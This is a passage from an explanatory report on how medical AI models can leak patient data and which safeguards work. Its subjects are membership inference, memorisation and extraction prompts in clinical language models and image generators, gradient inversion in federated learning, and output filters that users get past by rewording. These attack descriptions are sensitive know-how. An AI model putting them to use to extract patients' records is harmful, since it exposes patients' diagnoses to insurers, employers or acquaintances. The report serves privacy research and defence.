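The attack can sometimes work with an incomplete record. Knolle and colleagues repeated it on the emergency records after blanking out all but 20 of 64 items, leaving the patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. They also repeated it on electrocardiograms using only one of the 12 signals, similar to what many smartwatches record. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients still had high scores. This makes it more plausible that an employer or insurer could use information obtained for another purpose to test whether someone's record was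 in the training data.

The attacker also needs the model's scores, which are easy to get if the developer has released the model publicly. Training the model across several hospitals without moving any records would not prevent the attack, because it works on the finished model. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls or differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one record.

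### How sure can an attacker be?

An AUC of 0.98 does not make a positive result 98% certain to be right. That also depends on how likely the person was to be in the training data to begin with. If that probability is p, the chance that a positive result is correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of members that the attack detects and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Take Anna's example again, with a gap of 3 between the two groups of models. If the attacker sets the threshold so that only 1% of models trained without her scan would give a positive result, about 75% of models trained with it would do so. A positive result is then 99% likely to be right if there was an even chance that she was in the data, 89% if the chance was one in ten, and 43% if it was one in a hundred. A stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises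 the last figure to 82%, but then the attack misses more than half of the real cases.

Real attackers would also have trouble choosing a threshold, since they can't check their results against the true list of training patients. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested a strong version of the attack, with 256 reference models, under this constraint. On a standard set of everyday photographs, and with ordinary precautions against overfitting, a positive result was right about 91% of the time if 10% of candidates were in the training set and 67% if 1% were. The attack also flagged a considerably different set of images when they repeated the experiment. They did not use medical data, and Knolle and colleagues did not report how often a positive result would be right at these lower base rates.

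Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, make the strongest case that these attacks pose little threat. They reviewed 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset, mostly non-medical, and found none in which the attack was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that had not overfitted. They also argue that if the training data include everyone in a group, no attack is needed to learn that a particular member is in them. If the data include only some of the group, a person whom the attack flags can say that the model must have trained on someone else with the same details. They conclude that developers may be giving up accuracy for protection that patients don't need, and that the lost accuracy could do harm when the model diagnoses rare diseases.

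Parts of this argument are weaker for medical models. Many people share an age, sex and postcode, but nobody else has Anna's chest scan, so she could not plausibly claim the model had trained on someone else's identical image. Knolle and colleagues' models performed close to published standards, and their attack on the public models required few resources. The critics also require a positive result to be right at least 95% of the time. That standard would be reasonable for an accusation in court, but an insurer can raise a premium over a modest increase in risk. Jebreel and colleagues accept that a less certain result could still give someone a lead to investigate.

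A patient could also use the test as evidence. If Anna suspected that a vendor had trained on her scan without permission, she or an auditor could run the test on the vendor's model. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) finds that false positives make such evidence unreliable for individual records. In its experiments, the attacks were better at showing that a model had trained on records of a certain kind than on one particular record.

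### Attacks outside research

Knolle and colleagues carried out their attacks on public research data. The OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes their study rather than a real breach.

A real attack would be hard to notice. It may need only one query, which would look to the hospital like a doctor's, and a person charged more for insurance would have no reason to suspect a diagnostic model. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that no one had tried. The attack would be useful to someone who has part of a person's record and wants to learn the rest, such as an insurer with an applicant's blood results and access to a cancer model. It would be of little use to a thief who already had a hospital's named records.

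## Can generative models reproduce details from patients' records?

A diagnostic classifier returns only a score, but a generative model returns text, images or sequences of medical codes, which can contain parts of its training data. If Anna's notes were in that data, someone who typed the beginning of one into the model might get the rest, including the sentence about her drinking.

Memorisation means that a model retains details of particular training records, beyond the general patterns in them. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the first part of a record, having it repeatedly add the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and checking whether the result matches the rest of the record. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out that the same test works on coded records, with a patient's early history as the prompt and later events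 as the continuation to recover.

### Telling recall from a good guess

A match between a model's output and a patient's record does not prove memorisation, because much of medicine is predictable. If a prompt lists insulin and the model adds diabetes, it has not recalled a particular patient, since it would have added diabetes even for someone who was never in the training data.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* gives two harder examples from a model of hospital records. The researchers removed all codes for the sensitive condition from each prompt and generated many possible futures for the patient. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and HIV appeared in more than 30% of the futures. That is a reasonable medical inference, since low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with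 a history of falls who had briefly visited the emergency department. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the futures, although little in the prompt suggested it. The model might have memorised this patient's record or learned that middle-aged people who keep falling often abuse alcohol.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations by changing only the patient's age in the prompt. A model that had memorised one patient's record should stop making the prediction when the age is slightly wrong. In the two cases the paper reports in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

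A firmer test compares patients whose records were used in training with patients whose records were not. Researchers match the two groups on age, sex and similar traits, then give the model the same kind of prompt for both. If the model identifies HIV correctly as often in both groups, it is predicting the diagnosis. Any additional accuracy for the training patients comes from their records.

Another control is a canary, a piece of random information planted in the training data. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each patient and adds the label A or B to the end of the chart. The rest of Anna's chart gives no clue to her label, so a model that predicts these labels better than chance must have retained something about individual patients. The developer has to plant canaries before training, so an auditor can't add them to a finished model.

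### Models trained on notes

Early results were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it. Their simple probes did not extract protected health information to any meaningful extent. But BERT was small by current standards and was not designed to write long passages.

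In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to diagnose patients. They trained it on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health and left the identifiers in. The model's first diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6% before the training. The researchers then gave the model the start of each training record and checked whether its output matched the rest of the record for at least 30 tokens in a row.

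With a 50-token prompt, 2.3% of the outputs contained such a run, and with a 500-token prompt, 28.2% did. The figures for the original model, before fine-tuning, were 0.0% and 7.2% on the same prompts, so some of the matches must be standard phrases. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how a hospital's doctors usually word their notes, which would produce more matches even if the model memorised no patient's record. Testing the model on patients left out of training would show how much of the increase came from learning this usual wording.

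In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (PHI) that the researchers confirmed against the patients' notes. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not all the names belonged to patients, since the paper's example is a doctor's signature on a report.

Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes. They found 98 sensitive details that the standard definition of PHI leaves out. Nineteen of these were mentions of alcohol, drug use or similar history, a category that would include Anna's drinking.

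Memorisation can also begin before a model overfits. In a medical version of Llama 3, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Further passes reduced accuracy and increased memorisation. Stopping training when accuracy peaks therefore reduces the leakage of training data but does not eliminate it.

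### What an appointment reminder can draw out

An attacker who has the first 500 tokens of a patient's note already knows a lot. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) asked what people with less information could learn. They further trained a general 9-billion-weight language model on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices across the United States.

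The least informed attacker knew only the patient's age, sex, marital status, job and number of children, which an acquaintance might know. Others also had the patient's name, or the name and a partial list of medicines. A different attacker knew the patient's name, date of birth, most recent visit date, clinician and practice, which might appear in an appointment reminder. Anna's former husband could know most of these details.

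When the model was given the appointment details, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained at least one run of 30 tokens from that patient's real notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so the details of one visit led the model to reproduce text about others.

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured whether the generated notes revealed six sensitive diagnoses, even in different words: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. For each diagnosis they selected 400 patients, half from the training data and half from outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. About half of the patients had the diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for patients in the training data. The last column shows how much higher their average AUC was than that of the matched patients outside the training data.

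| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.61 | 0.55 | +0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.593 | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.024 |
| Name and appointment details | 0.739 | 0.91 | 0.82 | +0.223 |

Public facts gave the attacker no advantage against people in the training data, but appointment details gave a large one, particularly for HIV, where the gain in AUC was 0.32. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for matched patients outside the training data, which is no better than chance.

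Ronaghi and colleagues calculated the figures for abortion and HIV only from generated notes that referred to the diagnosis. On average across all the prompts, only about a third of the notes did, so an attacker would often get no answer. When the appointment details led the model to attribute HIV, an abortion or bipolar disorder to a patient, it was right at least 98% of the time. But about half of the patients tested had the diagnosis, whereas only 0.9% of those in the training data had HIV, so an attacker who tried everyone would get a larger share of wrong diagnoses.

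The 95.9% figure also overstates the harm because a generated note could count towards it by reproducing only standard text. Doctors' software fills notes with such text, including lists of symptoms that the patient does not have. Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the matching tokens as template text. About 45% of the matching passages appeared in more than one patient's records, and 4.9% appeared in the records of more than 8,000 patients.

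The researchers also chose conditions that would show the worst harm. Every training patient had at least one of the six diagnoses, and the notes still contained identifiers. The model had not been given the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more responsive to requests for private details. The study therefore shows that a model can reveal a diagnosis to someone who has only ordinary information, but not how often models in hospitals would do so.

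### Models trained on codes

Models of coded records have leaked much less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Two were the sensitive-diagnosis and changed-age tests. The other four compared generated futures with real ones, checked whether diagnoses could be read from the model's internal representation of a patient, checked whether it was possible to tell if a patient's records were in the training data, and looked separately at patients with rare conditions and those over 85.

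The model predicted infectious disease with an AUC of 0.55 when given only demographic details and 0.74 when given the first 50 codes of a patient's record. This rise is not evidence of memorisation, because a model that had memorised no patients would also improve with more information. Even with 50 codes, the model put an infectious disease in more than 30% of generated futures for only 1.8% of the patients who had one. The reconstructions closest to real records consisted mostly of routine blood tests with normal results. The internal representation revealed nothing useful about diagnoses, and the membership test found no significant difference.

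In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added the controls that separate recall from prediction. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and held back others for comparison. They selected 300 training patients and 300 held-back patients diagnosed with depression. For each patient, they prompted the model with just enough of the record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, and generated 20 continuations.

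For patients with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for those the model had trained on and 16.8% for those it had not. For patients who had never had the diagnosis, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model could predict depression slightly, but no better for patients it had trained on. The test could have missed some memorisation, because in about a third of the patients with depression the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth code, often too late for the continuation to reach.

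The same researchers trained a second model with a random A or B at the end of every chart. To measure recall, they converted the model's scores for the two labels into a probability for the correct one,

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀))

where z₁ is the score for the patient's real label and z₀ is the score for the other. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest. The model had therefore retained something, but very little about any one person. It gave the correct label a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients and the wrong label a probability above 55% for 22,311, so an attacker who trusted those answers would be right 58% of the time. Only two patients had a label with a probability above 75%, and for one of them it was the wrong label.

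The test could detect strong memorisation. When Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, the test recovered their labels with an AUC of 1.000. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak signal, with an AUC of 0.54, in a membership test on a language model fine-tuned with MIMIC-IV data.

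### Image generators

Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images, can copy the patient scans they were trained on. This is a problem for researchers who hope to share synthetic scans instead of real ones, on the assumption that a synthetic scan belongs to no patient. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained these models on coronary CT scans, knee and brain MRI scans, and X-rays, then generated as many images as each training set contained. On average, 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of training scans, and 37.2% of the training scans were copied at least once.

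Dar and colleagues used software to find copies, counting any synthetic image that was unusually similar to a training scan. Some unrelated scans also look alike, so they ran the software on X-rays that the generator had not trained on. It flagged 5.9% of these as copied, compared with 32.6% of the training X-rays. One radiologist then examined 50 of the flagged X-rays and judged six to be exact copies, 38 to be copies with small differences such as missing blood vessels, and six not to be copies. Two radiologists examined 25 of the flagged coronary scans and judged 16 and 22 of them, respectively, to be exact copies.

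These training sets were small, ranging from 242 coronary scans to 10,000 X-rays. When the researchers increased the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000 and kept the same number of passes through the data, the share copied fell from about 54% to 17.7%. Each patient's X-ray was therefore less likely to be copied, but the total number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

The replication rate also varies with the type of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, reviewers judged 90% of generated head CT scans to be replicas, but only 10% of generated MRI scans of blood vessels.

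### Why the results differ

Larger models tend to memorise more, and Ronaghi and colleagues' language model had about 180 times as many weights as Stibbe and colleagues' model of codes. Li and colleagues compared two versions of Meditron, a medical language model, on the clinical guidelines it had trained on. The version with 70 billion weights reproduced 30-token runs from the guidelines in 21.8% of outputs, compared with 10.5% for the version with 7 billion. Epic's latest model of patient histories has nearly 90 times as many weights as the one Stibbe and colleagues tested, so we can infer little from their result about how much Epic's model has memorised. Epic's model also trained on far more patients, which may reduce memorisation.

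Codes contain less to memorise than doctors' written notes. Stibbe and colleagues' model used a vocabulary of only 4,509 codes. Their software removed the original dates and sorted each measurement into one of ten ranges. A note keeps the doctor's exact words, and an unusual sentence may appear in only one patient's record.

Doctors also often copy text from one visit's note into the next, so a model may train on the same sentence about a patient many times. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the matching passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deleting exact duplicates before training would not solve this problem. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

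Identifiers let an attacker target a particular patient. In Ronaghi and colleagues' training data, a patient's name and birth date appeared near the diagnoses, so a prompt containing them led the model towards that patient's notes. If the hospital had first removed the names and birth dates, the same prompt should have worked much less well, though the model might still have memorised the text. Li and colleagues tested Me-LLaMA, which was trained on de-identified hospital notes, and found 30-token runs from the notes in 15.3% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the model it was built from. An attacker who obtained such a passage would need some other clue to know whose it was.

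Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron for a new task, it still reproduced most of the same passages from its earlier training data. A hospital that adapts another organisation's model may therefore acquire any details the model has memorised about that organisation's patients.

### Rating the risk

Tonekaboni and colleagues propose rating a leak by what someone must already know about a patient and by what the model reveals. The prior knowledge ranges from nothing to information linked to that particular patient, such as a medicine list or a scan. The revealed information ranges from details that someone could link to a patient with outside help to information that identifies the patient directly.

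In one hypothetical scenario, a company releases a generator of brain MRI scans. A user asks for an ordinary scan with slight blurring from movement, without naming a patient, and gets a near-replica of a real person's scan. Any user could trigger this leak by accident, because it requires no knowledge of the patient. The unnamed image would do little harm by itself, but the risk would grow if people knew that the training scans came from one hospital's tumour clinic, or if someone had another scan to compare with the replica.

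The two axes help a developer decide how to respond to a leak. A leak that anyone can trigger calls for broader testing and tighter control over who uses the model. If triggering it requires the patient's full chart, the leak may matter less inside a hospital, where staff can already open the chart. But the ratings are qualitative, and Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has set clear criteria for when a leak requires action.

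The categories also fit some attacks badly. On the second axis, a name and telephone number rank above an HIV diagnosis without a name. But in Ronaghi and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies the name and the model only needs to supply the diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues do say that developers should consider how sensitive the information is and how much it adds to what the attacker already knows. For someone like Anna, these considerations may matter more than whether the output contains her name, because the people most likely to misuse her diagnosis, such as an employer or a former husband, already know who she is.

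## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy sets a limit on how much a model can reveal about a patient, but reduces the model's accuracy. Removing names from the records and stopping training early also reduce what the model can reveal, but without setting a limit. Other safeguards control where the records go or who can use the finished model.

### Differential privacy

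Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with Anna's record and once without it. Differential privacy requires the two results to be hard to tell apart. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard form:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

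D and D′ are two sets of records that differ by one record, M is the training method, and O is any set of possible outcomes. For example, O could be all models that are more than 99% confident about Anna's scan. If 10% of training runs without her scan produce such a model, then at ε = 1 at most about 27% plus δ of runs with her scan can produce one. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ term allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records.

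When δ is zero, ε also limits how often an attacker can guess membership correctly. Suppose there is an even chance that Anna's record was used. The definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR and, for the opposite answer, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR), where TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. The attacker's accuracy A is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so adding the two inequalities gives A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A), or

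A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the attacker is right at most 73% of the time. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing. The limits also depend on the starting odds. If the attacker starts with a 1% chance that Anna is in the data, a positive result can raise it to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but to 97% at ε = 8. These limits are for the best possible attack, and real attacks usually do worse.

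Rahimian and colleagues apply the formula to their hypothetical heart patient, whose insurer would add $600 to the premium if it learned of the condition. If the patient joins a trial that researchers analyse at ε = 1, the results can raise the insurer's estimate of the stroke risk, initially 0.01%, by at most 0.017 percentage points, which would add about $5 to the premium.

In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each record, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to fit that record better. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. Private training first shortens any gradient g that is longer than a chosen limit C, multiplying it by C/‖g‖. If Anna's unusual scan produces a gradient ten times the limit, the program cuts it to a tenth of its length. It then adds random noise in proportion to C, which makes it hard to tell from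 the result whether her gradient was included.

Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, the total ε. Simple addition over 10,000 steps would make the total 10,000 times the ε of one step, but tighter accounting reduces this to roughly 100 times. Queries to the finished model use no more of the budget. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly in their theory section, but their discussion wrongly treats such queries as adding to the total. A hospital does need to add to the total if it retrains the model on the same patients.

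The guarantee covers both membership tests and attempts to extract a patient's record, including attacks not yet invented. It does not stop a model from making accurate predictions about Anna from general medical patterns, or protect records stolen from the hospital.

### One record or one patient?

Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on electrocardiograms and mammograms. They trained sets of 200 models with different values of ε. The membership attack became less successful as ε fell, but at ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the limit that the guarantee implied.

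The guarantee still held, but it applied to single records, and many patients had several. The mammogram dataset had about 18 images per woman, and the privacy loss adds up across all of a woman's images. With 18 images at ε = 1 each, her own guarantee could be as weak as ε = 18, which is no practical protection. Some of the excess may also be due to chance, since the researchers used each patient's highest score.

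Knolle and colleagues conclude that developers need to apply the limit to each patient's records as a group. This also matters for doctors' notes. If doctors copy a sentence about Anna's drinking into ten notes, it could influence the model ten times. Protecting a patient's records as a group generally requires more noise for the same ε, so studies that protect single records probably understate the loss of accuracy.

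### The cost in accuracy

Mohammadi and colleagues found that models often stay close to their normal accuracy when ε is about 10, but often lose a lot of accuracy when ε is about 1. The table gives examples from their review, with ε in brackets.

| Task and measure | No privacy | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.90 | 0.87 (7.9) | 0.84 (0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (8.0) | 0.92 (0.5) |
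| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (10) | 81.6% (1) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99% | 95% (7.5) | 88% (0.9) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69% | 61% (10) | 43% (3) |

The settings that preserve accuracy therefore provide only very weak privacy guarantees. At ε = 10, the ceiling on an attacker's accuracy is 99.995%. Noise at this level can still weaken known attacks, but a developer who relies on it depends on tests of those attacks, much as with any other safeguard.

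Developers can recover some of the accuracy lost to differential privacy by starting from a model pretrained on similar data. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. Adding privacy at ε ≤ 1 lowered the average AUC from 0.846 to 0.668 for a model pretrained on labelled everyday photographs, but only from 0.871 to 0.821 for one pretrained on other chest X-rays.

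Even the smaller loss would affect patients. Averaged over five findings, the better model's sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and its specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. That means 31 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with a finding and 60 more false alarms per 1,000 patients without one. In tests on two of the datasets, training only a small set of added weights cut the loss in AUC by about half.

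The better model also benefited from earlier training without privacy protection on 153,255 X-rays from a Boston hospital, and the later privacy guarantee did not cover those patients. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made the first stage private too, at ε = 7.93, the average AUC at ε ≤ 1 was 0.772. In both stages they protected each image rather than each patient.

### Small patient groups

Differential privacy may reduce a model's accuracy most for unusual patients. Their records tend to produce large gradients, which the training program shortens, and there are few similar records to compensate. Membership attacks may also expose these patients the most, so the safeguard could protect them while making their diagnoses less accurate.

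The evidence on how privacy safeguards affect different patient groups is thin and mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that compared groups. In a study of speech disorders, the safeguards reduced model performance more for some age groups than for others. In a study of chest X-rays and CT scans, the loss in performance depended on how hard the diagnosis was and did not correlate with group size. It was largest for complex and rare conditions.

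Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared patients by age and sex. At ε ≤ 1, patients aged 70 or over had the least accurate results in 20 of 25 combinations of dataset and starting model. With the best starting model, privacy protection lowered the AUC of the worst-served group by 0.059, compared with 0.051 overall. The difference is small, but the study covered five common findings and did not compare patients by race, so it doesn't show how privacy protection affects ethnic minorities or patients with rare diseases.

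Knolle and colleagues are optimistic, citing research in which models lost little accuracy under strong privacy guarantees. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about language models. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, they report that stronger protection often substantially reduces clinical performance. They also warn that a simple implementation needs a lot of memory because it stores a separate gradient for every record.

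### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes and sends out a new version, and the process repeats many times. In a variant called swarm learning, the hospitals exchange the changes without a central server.

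Anna's scan never leaves her hospital, but the hospital calculates its update from her scan. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees the update tries to work backwards to the image. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates what update it would have produced, and keeps adjusting the noise until the two updates match. In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x and label y that minimise

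d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*))

where x* and y* are the real image and label, ∇L is the gradient each pair produces, and d measures the difference.

Researchers disagree about how well gradient inversion works outside the laboratory. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested it on modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They judged reconstruction improbable in up-to-date, performance-tuned systems, even when an update came from a single image. Only one of the detectors, a small one, was vulnerable, and only under an unusual training setting.

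Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company. They limited the attacker by assuming that the server follows the agreed procedure and only inspects what it receives. They also excluded attackers who use a second model already trained on such images, which they acknowledge can make the attack much stronger. They tested classifiers of everyday images.

Other researchers have extended the attack. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites work on recovering large batches of images, recovering text, and combining leaks from several training rounds. Aroua and colleagues describe a method that recovered much of the training text from a single language-model update. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) proposes finding the sensitive areas of a medical image and focusing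 protection on them. It reports a loss of less than 1% on a common accuracy score relative to other leading methods.

This uncertainty has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that one participant might reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tables of patient data, and we can't infer much about the risk to such data from the image experiments. The regulator has since come to view federated learning more favourably, provided that hospitals assess the specific risks.

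Hospitals can also encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the combined result. Some methods calculate directly on encrypted data, but Rahimian and colleagues say many organisations lack the computing resources for this. Adding differential privacy to the updates makes any images reconstructed from them much worse, although studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed found that some information still leaked.

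None of the encryption protects patients once training is over. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against membership attacks, because the finished model has learned from the same patients.

Federated learning and similar methods are often only slightly less accurate than pooling patient records. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,149 comparisons from 160 articles on these methods. Pooling the records gave better accuracy in 78% of the relevant comparisons but a better AUC in only 51%. When both approaches scored at least 0.80, the median advantage of pooling was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Federated models were also more accurate than models trained at a single hospital in 83% of comparisons, so a small hospital may gain a lot from taking part.

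Federated learning takes hospitals staff time and computing power. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a melanoma study in which experiments took several days because the images were large and the sites' computers differed in speed. Setting up the network also took considerable work. The server usually waits for every hospital to finish a round before starting the next, so the slowest hospital delays the others.

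### Synthetic records

A hospital can train a generative model on its real records and share the synthetic patient records the model produces. Researchers could then develop software or try out an analysis without seeing Anna's chart. If every synthetic patient were truly invented, the shared file would contain no real patient's record.

However, generators sometimes copy their training data. In the study by Dar and colleagues, more than two-thirds of synthetic scans were copies of training scans. Synthetic records can expose patient data in the same way, even if names were removed before training. Synthetic data must also reproduce rare combinations of conditions to be useful for studying rare diseases, and those combinations are the most likely to identify one person.

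Training the generator with differential privacy limits this risk. Researchers can then copy, share and analyse the output as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee. But the added privacy makes the data less useful. In one study of synthetic health records that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, the AUC fell from 0.80 without privacy to 0.68 at ε = 10 and 0.66 at ε = 1. In another, a widely used error score for synthetic heart MRI scans rose from 15.4 to 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1.

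A different technique has given better results at small values of ε. The developer splits the patients into separate groups and trains a model on each. The models vote on the label for each new example, and the developer adds noise to the vote count. The generator learns only from the noisy results. Anna's data is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. The method needs enough patients to train many separate models, which makes it a poor fit for rare diseases.

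### Secure research environments

A secure research environment lets analysts work on real records without taking copies away. They log in to a remote computer that holds the data and run their analysis there. The system blocks downloads and usually internet access. Before an analyst takes out a result, such as a table or chart, staff check that it doesn't reveal anything about individuals, as a count of one or two patients might. Epic runs Cosmos in a similar way, and European law will require such environments for many secondary uses of health records.

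Keeping patient data inside a secure environment makes linkage attacks much harder, although an analyst who recognises a patient can still tell others. It also preserves accuracy, because no one needs to add noise to the data. The main drawback is restricted access: analysts have to pass vetting, use the software and computing power available inside, and wait for staff to check their results. Someone must also pay to run the environment, and patients have to trust whoever runs it.

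Some environments use special hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory except while the processor is working on them. Aroua and colleagues explain that this can stop even a cloud company's administrators from reading the records. The hardware does not prevent a model's answers from revealing those records.

Trained models are hard to check before they leave the environment. Staff can read a table of 20 numbers, but they can't look through billions of weights to see whether a model has memorised Anna's notes. A dishonest analyst could even overfit a model on purpose to carry records out. The environment can avoid the problem by keeping the model inside and letting outsiders send it questions, though its answers may still leak patient data. If the model has to leave, someone needs to test it first.

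### Testing before release

Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release. Developers can run membership and extraction tests, check for canaries they planted in the training data, and have people try to make the models reveal private information by any means they can think of.

Developers need to report results for individual patients, because an average can hide the few who are most exposed. Knolle and colleagues found that even the stricter practice of measuring the attack's success at a very low false-positive rate did not reveal these patients, because it still combined everyone's results.

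A model that withstands one attack may still leak patient data under a better one developed later, so Tonekaboni and colleagues advise developers to keep testing after release. Developers who find a leak can restrict access, retrain the model or try to remove what it has memorised. These options work much better for a model on the developer's own server than for one that outsiders have already downloaded.

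Developers can also add a filter that blocks names or other private details in the model's output. This is cheap and may prevent accidents, but the information remains in the model's weights, and a persistent user may get around the filter by rewording the request. Developers can make this harder by limiting the number of queries and logging who sends them. These measures offer less protection against a membership test, which may need only one query.

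### How many systems use them?

The available counts cover published studies, not systems in clinical use. A review by Ting and co-authors (2024) covered 612 articles on federated learning in healthcare up to August 2023. Only about 32 (5.2%) involved real-life use, and most of the rest were proofs of concept.

Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, found that only a few of 38 studies reported real clinical deployment. They had already excluded 74 articles that lacked clinical validation, which would raise the share reporting deployment. Their paper also gives two different totals for the articles they read in full. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites, and eight mainly simulated separate hospitals. Eleven of the 22 clearly described their privacy or security measures.

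Differential privacy appears to be even rarer in practice. Rahimian and colleagues describe its large-scale use in healthcare as limited, with Israel's release of data from its national birth registry as a possible exception. Restricted environments cover far more patients because they include Cosmos, but the size of its database does not show how many clinical tools developers have built from it.

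## How does patient data escape when medical AI is in use?

Differential privacy and federated learning protect patients while a developer trains a model. Once hospitals use AI every day, patient data can also escape without an attack on the model, through a doctor's web browser, a recording app, a supplier's servers or the patient's own phone.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, found that one of its physicians had entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence, a chatbot that uses medical journals to answer doctors' questions. Monument Health blocked the tool, and its chief information officer then faced objections, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

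ICT&health cites a study of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the physicians' questions were about treating and managing patients, and such questions are hard to ask without describing a patient. Any verified physician can download the app free, so it could spread without hospitals' approval. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, reports that executives at Mount Sinai in New York learned from the company how popular the app was. A third of their 9,000 doctors were already regular users.

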